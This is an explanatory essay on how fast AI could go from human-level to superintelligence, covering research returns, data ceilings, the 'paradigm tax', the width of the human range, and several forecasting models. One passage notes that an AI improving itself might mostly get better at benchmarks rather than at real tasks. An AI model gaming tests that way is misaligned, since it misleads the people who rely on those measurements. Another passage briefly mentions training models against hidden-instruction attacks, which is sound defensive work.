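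Eth and Davidson estimate $r$ from how much human research went into past improvements. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI as a whole is higher, between about 1 and 4, because these estimates leave out some kinds of improvement, such as new abilities.

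These figures come from years when researchers also had more and more chips for their experiments. According to the forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, allowing for this cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. If software progress would be half as fast with a fixed amount of computing power for training, $r$ would also halve, from an estimated 1.4 to 0.7. Forethought thinks this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. But a shortage of chips would have this effect whether or not human level is special, so it is a separate problem from a slowdown at human level.

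### Data that no expert could supply

The slowdown view gives another reason to doubt that past progress will continue. Some of the measured gains in software probably came from better training data, which developers got from people. Forethought's September 2026 analysis examines what happens when that source runs out.

The human-quality ceiling is the level of the best data that people can supply. A skilled undergraduate's worked solution is below it, and a future superintelligence's solution would be above it. Filtering out bad text and making more examples like the good ones both bring training data closer to the ceiling, but neither can raise it above that level.

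In some fields, developers already work close to the limit of human expertise. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models to train its AI. Scale AI, which supplies training data, has moved from crowd workers towards credentialed experts. Both companies are collecting skills that people already have, so the experts don't need to improve before they can demonstrate them.

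AI has to construct any training data that is above human level. It could train on answers it reached by thinking for longer, or invent practice tasks. Today a developer can train a model to rebuild a complicated program that people wrote. But to train a model to write better software than any that exists, somebody has to design a task with no finished example to copy.

Producing data above human level is harder than extraction, but developers can already do some of it. An expert can set a problem that no person could solve and still check the answer, so a model that solves it produces such data.

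### Techniques that nobody has written about

AI that does AI research could also fall behind because of its own discoveries. Current models need far more examples than people do to learn something. They can work with the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that explain or use it. They could have trouble working with a newly discovered design because few such examples would exist.

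If AI invents a successor to the Transformer, the existing literature won't cover it. AI might then do worse than human researchers at working with the techniques it invented, even if it matches them on the ones it inherited. Forethought calls the effort needed to close this gap the "paradigm tax".

Forethought argues that adding an AI's paper about its discovery to the next model's training data wouldn't be enough, because models didn't learn the Transformer from the original paper alone. The next model would need many varied examples of the new technique in use, and models often learn less well from text written by AI than from text written by people. AI could still generate millions of examples, or researchers could find training methods that need fewer, but either would take effort that AI companies don't need today. A company could avoid this extra work by staying with familiar techniques,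 but then it would give up promising new ones.

People also start with little experience of a new technique and have to learn it. Forethought expects AI to eventually become much better at this than people, because it can read everything about a technique and thousands of copies can practise it at once. Having to learn new techniques is therefore mainly a problem early in an intelligence explosion, when AI matches human researchers by being fast, numerous and well read rather than by learning quickly.

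### Does the handicap stay the same size?

Forethought concludes that the human-quality ceiling and the paradigm tax would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it from accelerating. In its example, without these two effects, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With them, the steps take six months and one and a half months. Human data can't help with either step, so losing it makes both harder by about the same proportion, and the second step is still much quicker than the first.

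A longer series shows how much depends on that proportion staying the same. Suppose that without any handicap the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes half as long as the one before. All the steps together take

$$12+6+3+1.5+\dots=\frac{12}{1-\frac{1}{2}}=24\text{ months}$$

If every step takes 50% longer, the total is 36 months. But if the slowdown factor doubles at every step, it cancels the halving of step times, and every step takes 12 months.

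| Handicap | First four steps, in months | All steps together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 24 |
| A single delay of 6 months | 18, 6, 3, 1.5 | 30 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 | 36 |
| Starts at nothing, then multiplies step times by 1.5, 2.25 and so on | 12, 9, 6.75, 5.06 | 48 |
| Starts at nothing, then multiplies step times by 2, 4 and so on | 12, 12, 12, 12 | no limit |

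If each step is a fourfold improvement in software, the top row corresponds to an $r$ of 2. A constant handicap leaves $r$ at 2. A handicap that grows by 50% at every step lowers the effective $r$ to about 1.3, and one that doubles at every step lowers it to 1.

The paradigm tax might cause only one delay, because once AI companies have a training method that needs few examples, later techniques add no further delay. Losing human data looks more like the third row, since it affects every step. Even then, half of the 12-month delay comes in the first step and another quarter in the second. People living through this would see something much more like a stall near human level than permanently slower progress.

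Forethought's argument shows that losing human data is not by itself a reason for the handicap to grow, because the data are as absent at the tenth step as at the first. But the difficulty of replacing the data could change. It may stay the same in mathematics, where a program can check a superhuman proof as reliably as a student's. In fields where people have to judge the answers, the handicap may grow as their judgements become less reliable. Choosing which research to pursue is partly a skill that people have to judge.

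The estimates of $r$ have a similar problem. Researchers made them while human data were available, and Forethought thinks it quite plausible that better data produced a large share of the gains. If AI has to construct all of its better data, $r$ could be lower than the estimates, even if it was above 1 before.

It could also be higher. Data may have become gradually harder to improve as they approached the ceiling. If so, past progress already includes a drag that grew each year. The drag would stop growing at the ceiling, and progress would then accelerate more than past trends imply. Forethought thinks a sudden change at the ceiling is more likely, because extracting data and constructing them are different kinds of work.

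Forethought's author would be surprised if the two handicaps together made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is a guess, not a calculation, and the delay it allows depends on how long the explosion would otherwise take. Doubling a five-month explosion adds five months, while doubling the 24 months in the table adds 24.

The effect may also be much smaller. Forethought admits that training data are already near the human-quality ceiling in many fields, and considers it plausible that software progress in those fields hasn't slowed. If it hasn't, losing human data must matter little. The faster growth that Epoch AI has measured since April 2024 is some evidence for this, but developers were also spending more, which could have kept up the pace even if each improvement had become harder. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen steeply over the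 past two years, and that by some guesses they use about 20% of their computing power to generate data. A better test would compare progress with effort in each field.

### How long could AI stay near human level first?

Forethought measures the length of the explosion from what it calls AI–human parity, when an AI company would make about as much research progress using only its AIs as using only its human researchers. The two together would do much better than either alone. Forethought roughly guesses that the company would then have ten times as much research labour, making software progress about three times as fast and AI progress overall about twice as fast.

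A shortage of data could cause a longer delay before human parity than after it. Forethought says less about the period before parity but thinks the delay might be significant. AI can learn from plenty of code, but much less material shows good judgement about which experiments are worth running. If skills from reinforcement learning don't transfer well, developers may have to build separate training material for most parts of AI research.

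Cotton-Barratt's forecast is mostly about this earlier period. In 2023 he thought it plausible that language models would bring several years of transformative growth before anything much stranger happened. He expected them to automate expert advice, management and perhaps software development first. Research would be harder to automate, as would "executive capacity", his term for the ability to decide how the world should be different and carry out a plan to change it. For a while, people working with AI would probably do both better than AI could alone. Even without exceeding human ability at any single task, models could change the economy during these years because they would be fast and cheap.

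But he did not expect the slow period to last. He thought that if models could improve themselves by training on their own more careful answers, they might within a year make centuries of progress in how to think. His estimate of several years is compatible with Forethought's estimate that the explosion would take twice as long, because most of his years come before the explosion begins.

A commenter on Kosoy's post about the imitation plateau argued that the plateau would last for years only if nobody could run human-level imitators at faster than human speed and the imitators remained less capable than very intelligent people. Otherwise, they would speed up all technology, including AI. On this view, the length of the plateau depends on how much spare computing power there is, not on which ingredients of intelligence are missing. Judging from the cost of running GPT-3, the commenter concluded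 that there was already enough computing power.

Kosoy agreed that computing power was the main factor, but replied that missing ingredients could be why computing power is scarce. An AI without them might need far more computing power to become superintelligent. Speeding up research with imitators might then still take years, while an AI with all the ingredients might improve explosively. Kosoy also doubted that training a new imitator on the improved output of many old ones would work, because that output might be too complicated to imitate.

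Eth and Davidson give figures that could support either side. The computing power used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected that number to rise to many millions within a few years. If each copy matched a top researcher, AI research would gain an enormous workforce. But the first AI to match experts may have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

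One estimate is that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. At that pace, making up for a thousandfold disadvantage would take ten doublings, or five years. The actual time is expected to be shorter, because software progress should speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

A shortage of experts could also prolong the plateau. Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for leading AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist hidden instructions in the material they read, and the company needs experts to design these attacks. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that there are only so many good specialists to hire. He warned that building environments too quickly would "just produce slop".

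A shortage of expert data may be less of a problem for AI research than for other fields. Kosoy is right that few people can demonstrate good AI research, but many of them already work at the AI companies that need the data. Those companies can also see where their models fail at research and build tests or examples for those weaknesses.

### Why sceptics expect more than a doubling

In July 2026, Transformer described a wider disagreement. Those who expect fast progress think AI could transform the world within months of starting to improve itself. Sceptics think this will take longer, perhaps five years or even 20 or more.

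A slowdown that only doubles the length of an intelligence explosion can't stretch it from months to 20 years. So the sceptics must think that progress won't accelerate as Forethought expects, or that AI can't learn most things without gathering data in the outside world.

Tom Reed, whom Transformer interviewed, makes the second argument. He thinks the need for data will slow even the research that improves AI, because that research includes running huge computing clusters and producing the chips inside them. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, Reed suspects that AI would need months of recordings, that the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and that learning how to use them would take longer still. He expects many small delays like these to add several years to takeoff. He also thinks even a very good automated researcher would probably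 be worse at inventing new paradigms.

Reed warns in his own essay that the intelligence explosion could be partly an illusion. An AI improving itself in isolation would train against benchmarks, so it might seem to approach superintelligence while mostly getting better at tests.

Forethought replies that a trained network differs from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero learning method trained networks to master both games. Similarly, AI might develop a better learning method on digital tasks and then use it to learn jobs it had never seen. Companies could check this in advance by developing a method on mathematics and programming and then testing it on something very different, such as accounting software.

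If AI could learn as quickly as people do, collecting the data it needed would not take long. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience in every job after four months. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

Forethought is less sure that companies would hand over the recordings, since their private knowledge often keeps them ahead of competitors. Even if every company would gain if they all sold their data, each might gain more by being the last holdout. Forethought thinks contracts could solve much of this, for example by giving a company exclusive use of the AI trained on its data.

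The disagreement is mostly about how AI would learn, and evidence from current AI can't settle it. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, told the publication Transformer that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so very efficient learning is possible. Sceptics point to self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop, partly because it isn't safe to learn by crashing. More efficient learning would reduce the number of miles a car needs, but mistakes on the road would still be just as dangerous.

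### How much AI research does AI do now?

AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

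In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But AI progress doesn't speed up by as much, because experiments still have to wait for chips. In April, Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI progress would double only if staff worked about five times as fast.

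The best outside evidence on the overall effect is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took eleven weeks, included interviews with about 15 employees, and found that progress had become roughly twice as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

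*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Forethought expects the pace to roughly double at AI–human parity, but Claude leads only about a quarter of Anthropic's research. Forethought's figure is very rough, and AI that leads a quarter of the work may also help with much of the rest. Anthropic might also be closer to parity than its own estimate suggests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by 15 July, although METR agreed that the risk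 of catastrophe from them was low.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI can most easily produce data of better than human quality. A paradigm tax would be even harder to detect now, because it would appear only after AI had replaced many of the techniques that people have written about.

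## How fast would takeoff be if human level is not special?

Even if AI passes human level without any change of pace, takeoff could last for years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares AI to a train that may pass Humanville Station without slowing down. But even a train at full speed takes a while to get through a large city. Suppose AI gains 10 points a year on some scale. If the best human is 5 points above an ordinary one, AI will cover that distance in six months. If the distance is 100 points, AI will need ten years at that rate.

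### Is an ordinary person almost as clever as Einstein?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both argue that the range of human intelligence is very narrow. Yudkowsky puts an ordinary person and Einstein at almost the same point on the scale of intelligence, whereas people tend to imagine a mouse at one end, Einstein at the other, and a chimpanzee and an ordinary person evenly spaced in between.

Scott Alexander retold the argument in 2017, in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. By any objective measure, such as the number of neurons or the amount of evolution it took, the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between mice and chimps. So if AI reached mouse level in 2020 and chimp level in 2030, going from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's needn't take another ten years. AI might match the ordinary person on 1 January 2040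 and Einstein on 2 January without speeding up, because the gap is so small.

### A machine is easier to break than to design

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts rejects the argument that because human brains are similar, it is easy to improve an AI from the level of the least capable human to that of the most capable. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. An amateur building a car from scratch might conclude that it will match the fastest soon after it matches the slowest.

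But the slowest rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank. Someone could repair it in an afternoon, because nearly all the design work for a fast car has already been done. The first car to go faster than two miles an hour was built before that work, and engineers needed about two more centuries to make cars fast.

Human brains may differ in the same way, as better and worse copies of one design. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, how much people differ depends on the balance between new mutations appearing and natural selection removing them. The same spread would exist whether a better brain was easy or nearly impossible to design, so its size is weak evidence of how fast engineers will cross the human range. Grace allows an exception if the most harmful mutations also tend to be the ones whose damage corresponds to the hardest design problems.

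This reply removes a reason to think that the human range is narrow for AI developers, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. A reader asked Grace whether computers might also improve quickly by becoming better copies of one design. She thought that would be odd, because the best existing AI is the best design anyone has, and developers who had worked hard on a good design would be unlikely to have only broken versions of it.

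Language models have since made the reader's suggestion look more plausible. Developers can get a much better model by training a larger version of an existing design on more text. That costs far more than fixing a fuel tank, but it doesn't require two centuries of invention.

### Why did chess take fifty years?

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw AI Impacts' data on games. Chess programs took about 50 years to get from beginner to champion, which is hard to explain if beginners and champions are nearly the same. He tried several ways to reconcile the argument with the data.

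He thought the mutations Grace cited could explain why people differ, but not why their differences should look large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

He next suggested that brains are badly suited to chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks, and it manages a few operations a second however powerful the computer is. A weak chess player may be using the brain in a similarly roundabout way, while a master has learned to apply much more of its power. On this account, the human range would be wide at chess and narrow at anything brains evolved to do. Driving seems to be a counterexample. It depends on seeing and moving, which brains do well, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled somewhere between the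 worst and the best human drivers.

Programs may spend years in the human range because they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car, for example, has faster reflexes than any person but may handle ice badly. Alexander still found it surprising that these strengths and weaknesses so often average out to somewhere in the human range. One of his readers suggested that this is because people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, which rules out tasks like filling in spreadsheets. If the reader is right, the record of games overstates how long AI takes to cross the human range, because it leaves out tasks that computers mastered almost at once.

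The explanation that Alexander thought fitted best was that Yudkowsky's picture is wrong, and that humans are so far above other animals that even the differences among them are large. He made up a scale to illustrate this:

| | Score | Year reached at 4 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 10 | 2.5 |
| Chimpanzee | 20 | 5 |
| Least able person | 50 | 12.5 |
| Average person | 100 | 25 |
| Einstein | 200 | 50 |

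An AI project that reached chimp level in five years and never slowed down would spend 37.5 of its first 50 years in the human range.

The biological evidence for such a scale is weak. Alexander cites a measure of brain size relative to body size that gives mice 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between mouse and chimp is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the gap between chimp and human is larger in points (5 against 2). He also mentions a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimps' brains range from 275 to 500, so the gap between the largest chimp brain and the smallest of the men's (550) is larger than the range among the men (450). But brain size is a poor guide to intelligence, and he treats the comparison as very rough.

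If Alexander is right, takeoff could still be fast. Evolution went from something like a chimp to humans in a short time, so intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. AI might then quickly cross even a very wide range of intelligence.

### How much computing power does it take?

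Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated how wide the human range is, measured in computing power. He measures ability in standard deviations above the median person in a field. In a profession of 2 million people whose ability follows a bell curve, someone 2 standard deviations above the median ranks about 50,000th, someone at 3 ranks about 2,700th, and someone at 4 ranks about 63rd. The best person is at about 5.

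Greenblatt applied this to Go in the comments on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), which predicts a very sudden takeoff. He put a skilled player at 2 standard deviations above the mean, the best human at 4.5 and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5. Earth has about 300,000 players, so finding one at 7.5 would take roughly 100 million Earths.

If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds $s$ standard deviations, getting from 2 to 7.5 requires

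$$10^{(7.5-2)/s}$$

times as much effective compute. Greenblatt put $s$ at 2 to 4 for AlphaZero and its relatives, and gave the result as 30 to 300 times. For AI in general, at the point where it matches top humans, he expects about 1.2. Then $5.5/1.2$ is about 4.6, and $10^{4.6}$ is about 40,000.

Converting this to years requires the growth rate of effective compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, puts it at roughly 10x a year. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt estimates about 15x a year.

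| Basis of the estimate | Standard deviations per tenfold | Effective compute needed | Time at 10 times a year | Time at 15 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain size, highest figure | 6 | 8 times | 11 months | 9 months |
| AlphaZero, fast end | 3.7 | 30 times | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| AlphaZero, slow end | 2.2 | 300 times | 2.5 years | 2.1 years |
| Greenblatt's general guess | 1.2 | 40,000 times | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |

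Every row assumes that progress stays steady through human level, but the slowest passage takes five times as long as the fastest. In the last row, at 10 times a year, AI would need about two years to get from the level of a skilled person to that of the best person, and another two and a half to build a lead of 3 standard deviations.

The figures for $s$ come from very different kinds of evidence. For Go, Greenblatt read the figure off a chart of one AlphaGo Zero training run. Between the 15th and the 40th hour, the program went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. He counts that as 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the computing power, or close to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. But progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and Go programs as a whole crossed the human range more slowly than this figure would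 predict.

The brain-size figure starts from the finding that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on intelligence tests. One standard deviation of brain size is about 12%, so a tenfold increase is about 20 successive increases of that size, which would add 6 standard deviations of intelligence. This extrapolates far beyond any real brain, and good genes or youth may make brains both larger and better. After several adjustments, Greenblatt gives a range of 2 to 6.

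Greenblatt's guess of 1.2 is based mainly on language models. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams for which human results are known. The gains ranged from 0.5 on the SAT, an American university entrance test, to 1.9 on a calculus exam. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 also improved by about one standard deviation at each step in programming and mathematics contests, with roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning each time. Greenblatt describes the result as a bit above 1 "with huge error bars". All of these models were below the best humans, so applying their pace to AI above that level assumes that the non-event view is right.

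Greenblatt also suspects that a constant $s$ makes progress at the very top of the human range look too fast. If each tenfold increase instead improved an AI's rank by a factor of 20, going from 50,000th to first in a profession of 2 million would take 3.6 tenfold increases, compared with 2.5 if each adds 1.2 standard deviations. He thinks ranks may describe the top of the human range better, while standard deviations work better above it. If so, AI progress measured in standard deviations would slow among the top experts and speed up again above them. That would look much like a stall caused by copying people, though it could come from the way human ability is distributed.

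Davidson measured the width of the human range in jobs instead of skill. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he estimated that AI able to do all human jobs would need 1 to 9 orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them, most likely about 4. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, that increase would take one to nine years.

These times would not hold if AI took over AI research. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automated the work, about as much as in five years at the normal pace. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, AI would cover the same 5.5 standard deviations in about nine months instead of four years. Progress would then speed up near human level because AI had become good enough to replace researchers, regardless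 of how it had learned.

### AI that does not learn by copying

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a much more sudden takeoff from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, because they lack what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence for such a core is that a single brain design, compact enough to fit in the genome, let humans invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors on the savannah needed.

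*Foom & Doom 1* predicts that, once researchers find this learning method, they will be able to train human-level AI on a single gaming graphics chip. Byrnes expects it to take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first version that does anything impressive to superintelligence. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of AI takeoff.

He expects such a short gap mainly because researchers would have little left to invent once they had found the simple core. He also argues that the gap will be short because the new AI wouldn't learn by imitating people. A language model becomes useful early because it can repeat what people have worked out long before it could work it out itself, but AI that has to understand everything for itself gets no such head start. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which began with random moves and needed a lot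 of work to reach the level of a skilled player, but very little more to go far beyond. For AI like that, becoming useful is nearly as hard as becoming superintelligent. Today's long period of half-competent AI would then be a side effect of learning from people, and the next kind of AI would skip it. Byrnes can therefore accept that imitation stalls near human level and still expect a very fast takeoff, which he doesn't think would even require AI to improve itself.

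Greenblatt replied that nearly every learning method can be combined with imitation, and that developers would probably do this because it gives useful results sooner. This would make progress more gradual. Byrnes answered that copying might get in the way. A language model that often sees people say something in a certain context will start saying it too. But if Alice hears Bob say something strange, she may ask him what he means, and a reflex to repeat it would do little to help her understand. Greenblatt pointed out that people learn a great deal from one another. He argued that, whether one calls this imitation or prediction, human data would help the new AI move through the human range more smoothly.

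DeepMind's Go programs offer some support to both. AlphaGo Zero did better without human games, as Byrnes would expect. But the developers first built the version that mixed human games with self-play, and it beat Lee Sedol more than a year before they announced AlphaGo Zero.

Greenblatt also objected that chess and Go programs took many years to cross the human range. Byrnes thinks it is better to compare today's language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and his new kind of AI to AlphaGo itself. Greenblatt noted that this would be a very different story, in which language models first automate a large share of human work and the new AI then needs a year or two and vast computing power to beat the best humans.

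If one gaming chip can train human-level AI, the times in the table above wouldn't apply, because developers wouldn't have to wait years for effective compute to grow. Getting 300 times as much would take at most 300 such chips, and 40,000 times as much would take at most 40,000. xAI's data centre already had more than that in 2025. Greenblatt doubts that the new method would start out so efficient, and thinks early versions might need about 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime. In that case, a company with a large cluster could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

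Another participant in the discussion argued that evolution can only make small changes that are useful at the time, so the brain must consist of many separate improvements, and an AI with just some of them should already be somewhat useful. A reader replied that inventors improved the steam engine step by step from cruder machines that worked, but somebody who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

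Another objection applies even if Byrnes is right about imitation. People learn most of what they know from other people, so AI that learned as people do might slow down once it had learned what people could teach it, for much the same reason as a language model.

Byrnes expected language models to help researchers find the new method only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. That now looks like an underestimate. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, cites an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast, though it thinks this is probably too high. It also cites preliminary evidence that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research judgement on tasks with checkable results. Neither shows that a language model can discover a new way of learning. But AI will probably already be doing much of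 the research by the time any such discovery comes, which is closer to what Greenblatt expects. He forecasts a takeoff of six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

### What forecasters assume above the best researcher

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a computer model of takeoff that tracks two skills, coding and "research taste" (choosing good research directions and learning from experiments). Once AI has automated coding, the next milestone is an AI whose taste matches the top human researcher's. The milestone after that is a superintelligent researcher, whose lead over the top human is twice the top human's lead over the median researcher at the same company. The model defines general superintelligence similarly, using the gap between the best humans and the median professional at nearly every mental task.

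If the top researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the superintelligent one would be 9 above it. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, the extra 6 would require five tenfold increases. That would take five years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or ten months if it grows a millionfold a year.

The AI Futures Project bases its estimate of how fast taste improves on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures. Its model assumes the non-event view, because it continues that pace above the best human until AI nears the limits of intelligence. If AI crossed the human range quickly because it could copy better experts, the model will overestimate its pace once it has passed them. The model also assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, guesses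 that treating data separately would make the model forecast the automation of coding slightly later.

Even with no slowdown at human level, better taste alone usually doesn't make progress speed up in the model. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% each takes less than 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 26 months in the median case, but just over three months if each takes 70% as long as the one before. The full model also includes a growing supply of chips and better coding, which shorten takeoff.

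In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy.

The group's earlier forecast was faster, although it assumed that much research remained. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimated that people working without AI would need 19 years (80% interval 2.3 to 380 years) to get from an AI that matches the top researcher to a superintelligent one. But it also estimated that AI would make research 25 times as fast at the start of this step and 250 times as fast at the end, so it put the two milestones four months apart, in July and November 2027.

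The AI Futures Project revised its model again in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The forecasters had assumed that AI benefits from a better algorithm as soon as somebody finds it. The model now includes the time needed to train a new AI with that algorithm, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Results from a forthcoming test of research taste also led Lifland to raise by about a tenth his estimate of how fast taste improves, which has the opposite effect. He now thinks a top researcher gets 4 times as much value from each experiment as a median one, up from 3.7.

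METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts only the period before AI overtakes human researchers and doesn't separate research taste from engineering. It warns that takeoff could be faster than the model implies if superhuman taste makes research orders of magnitude more efficient.
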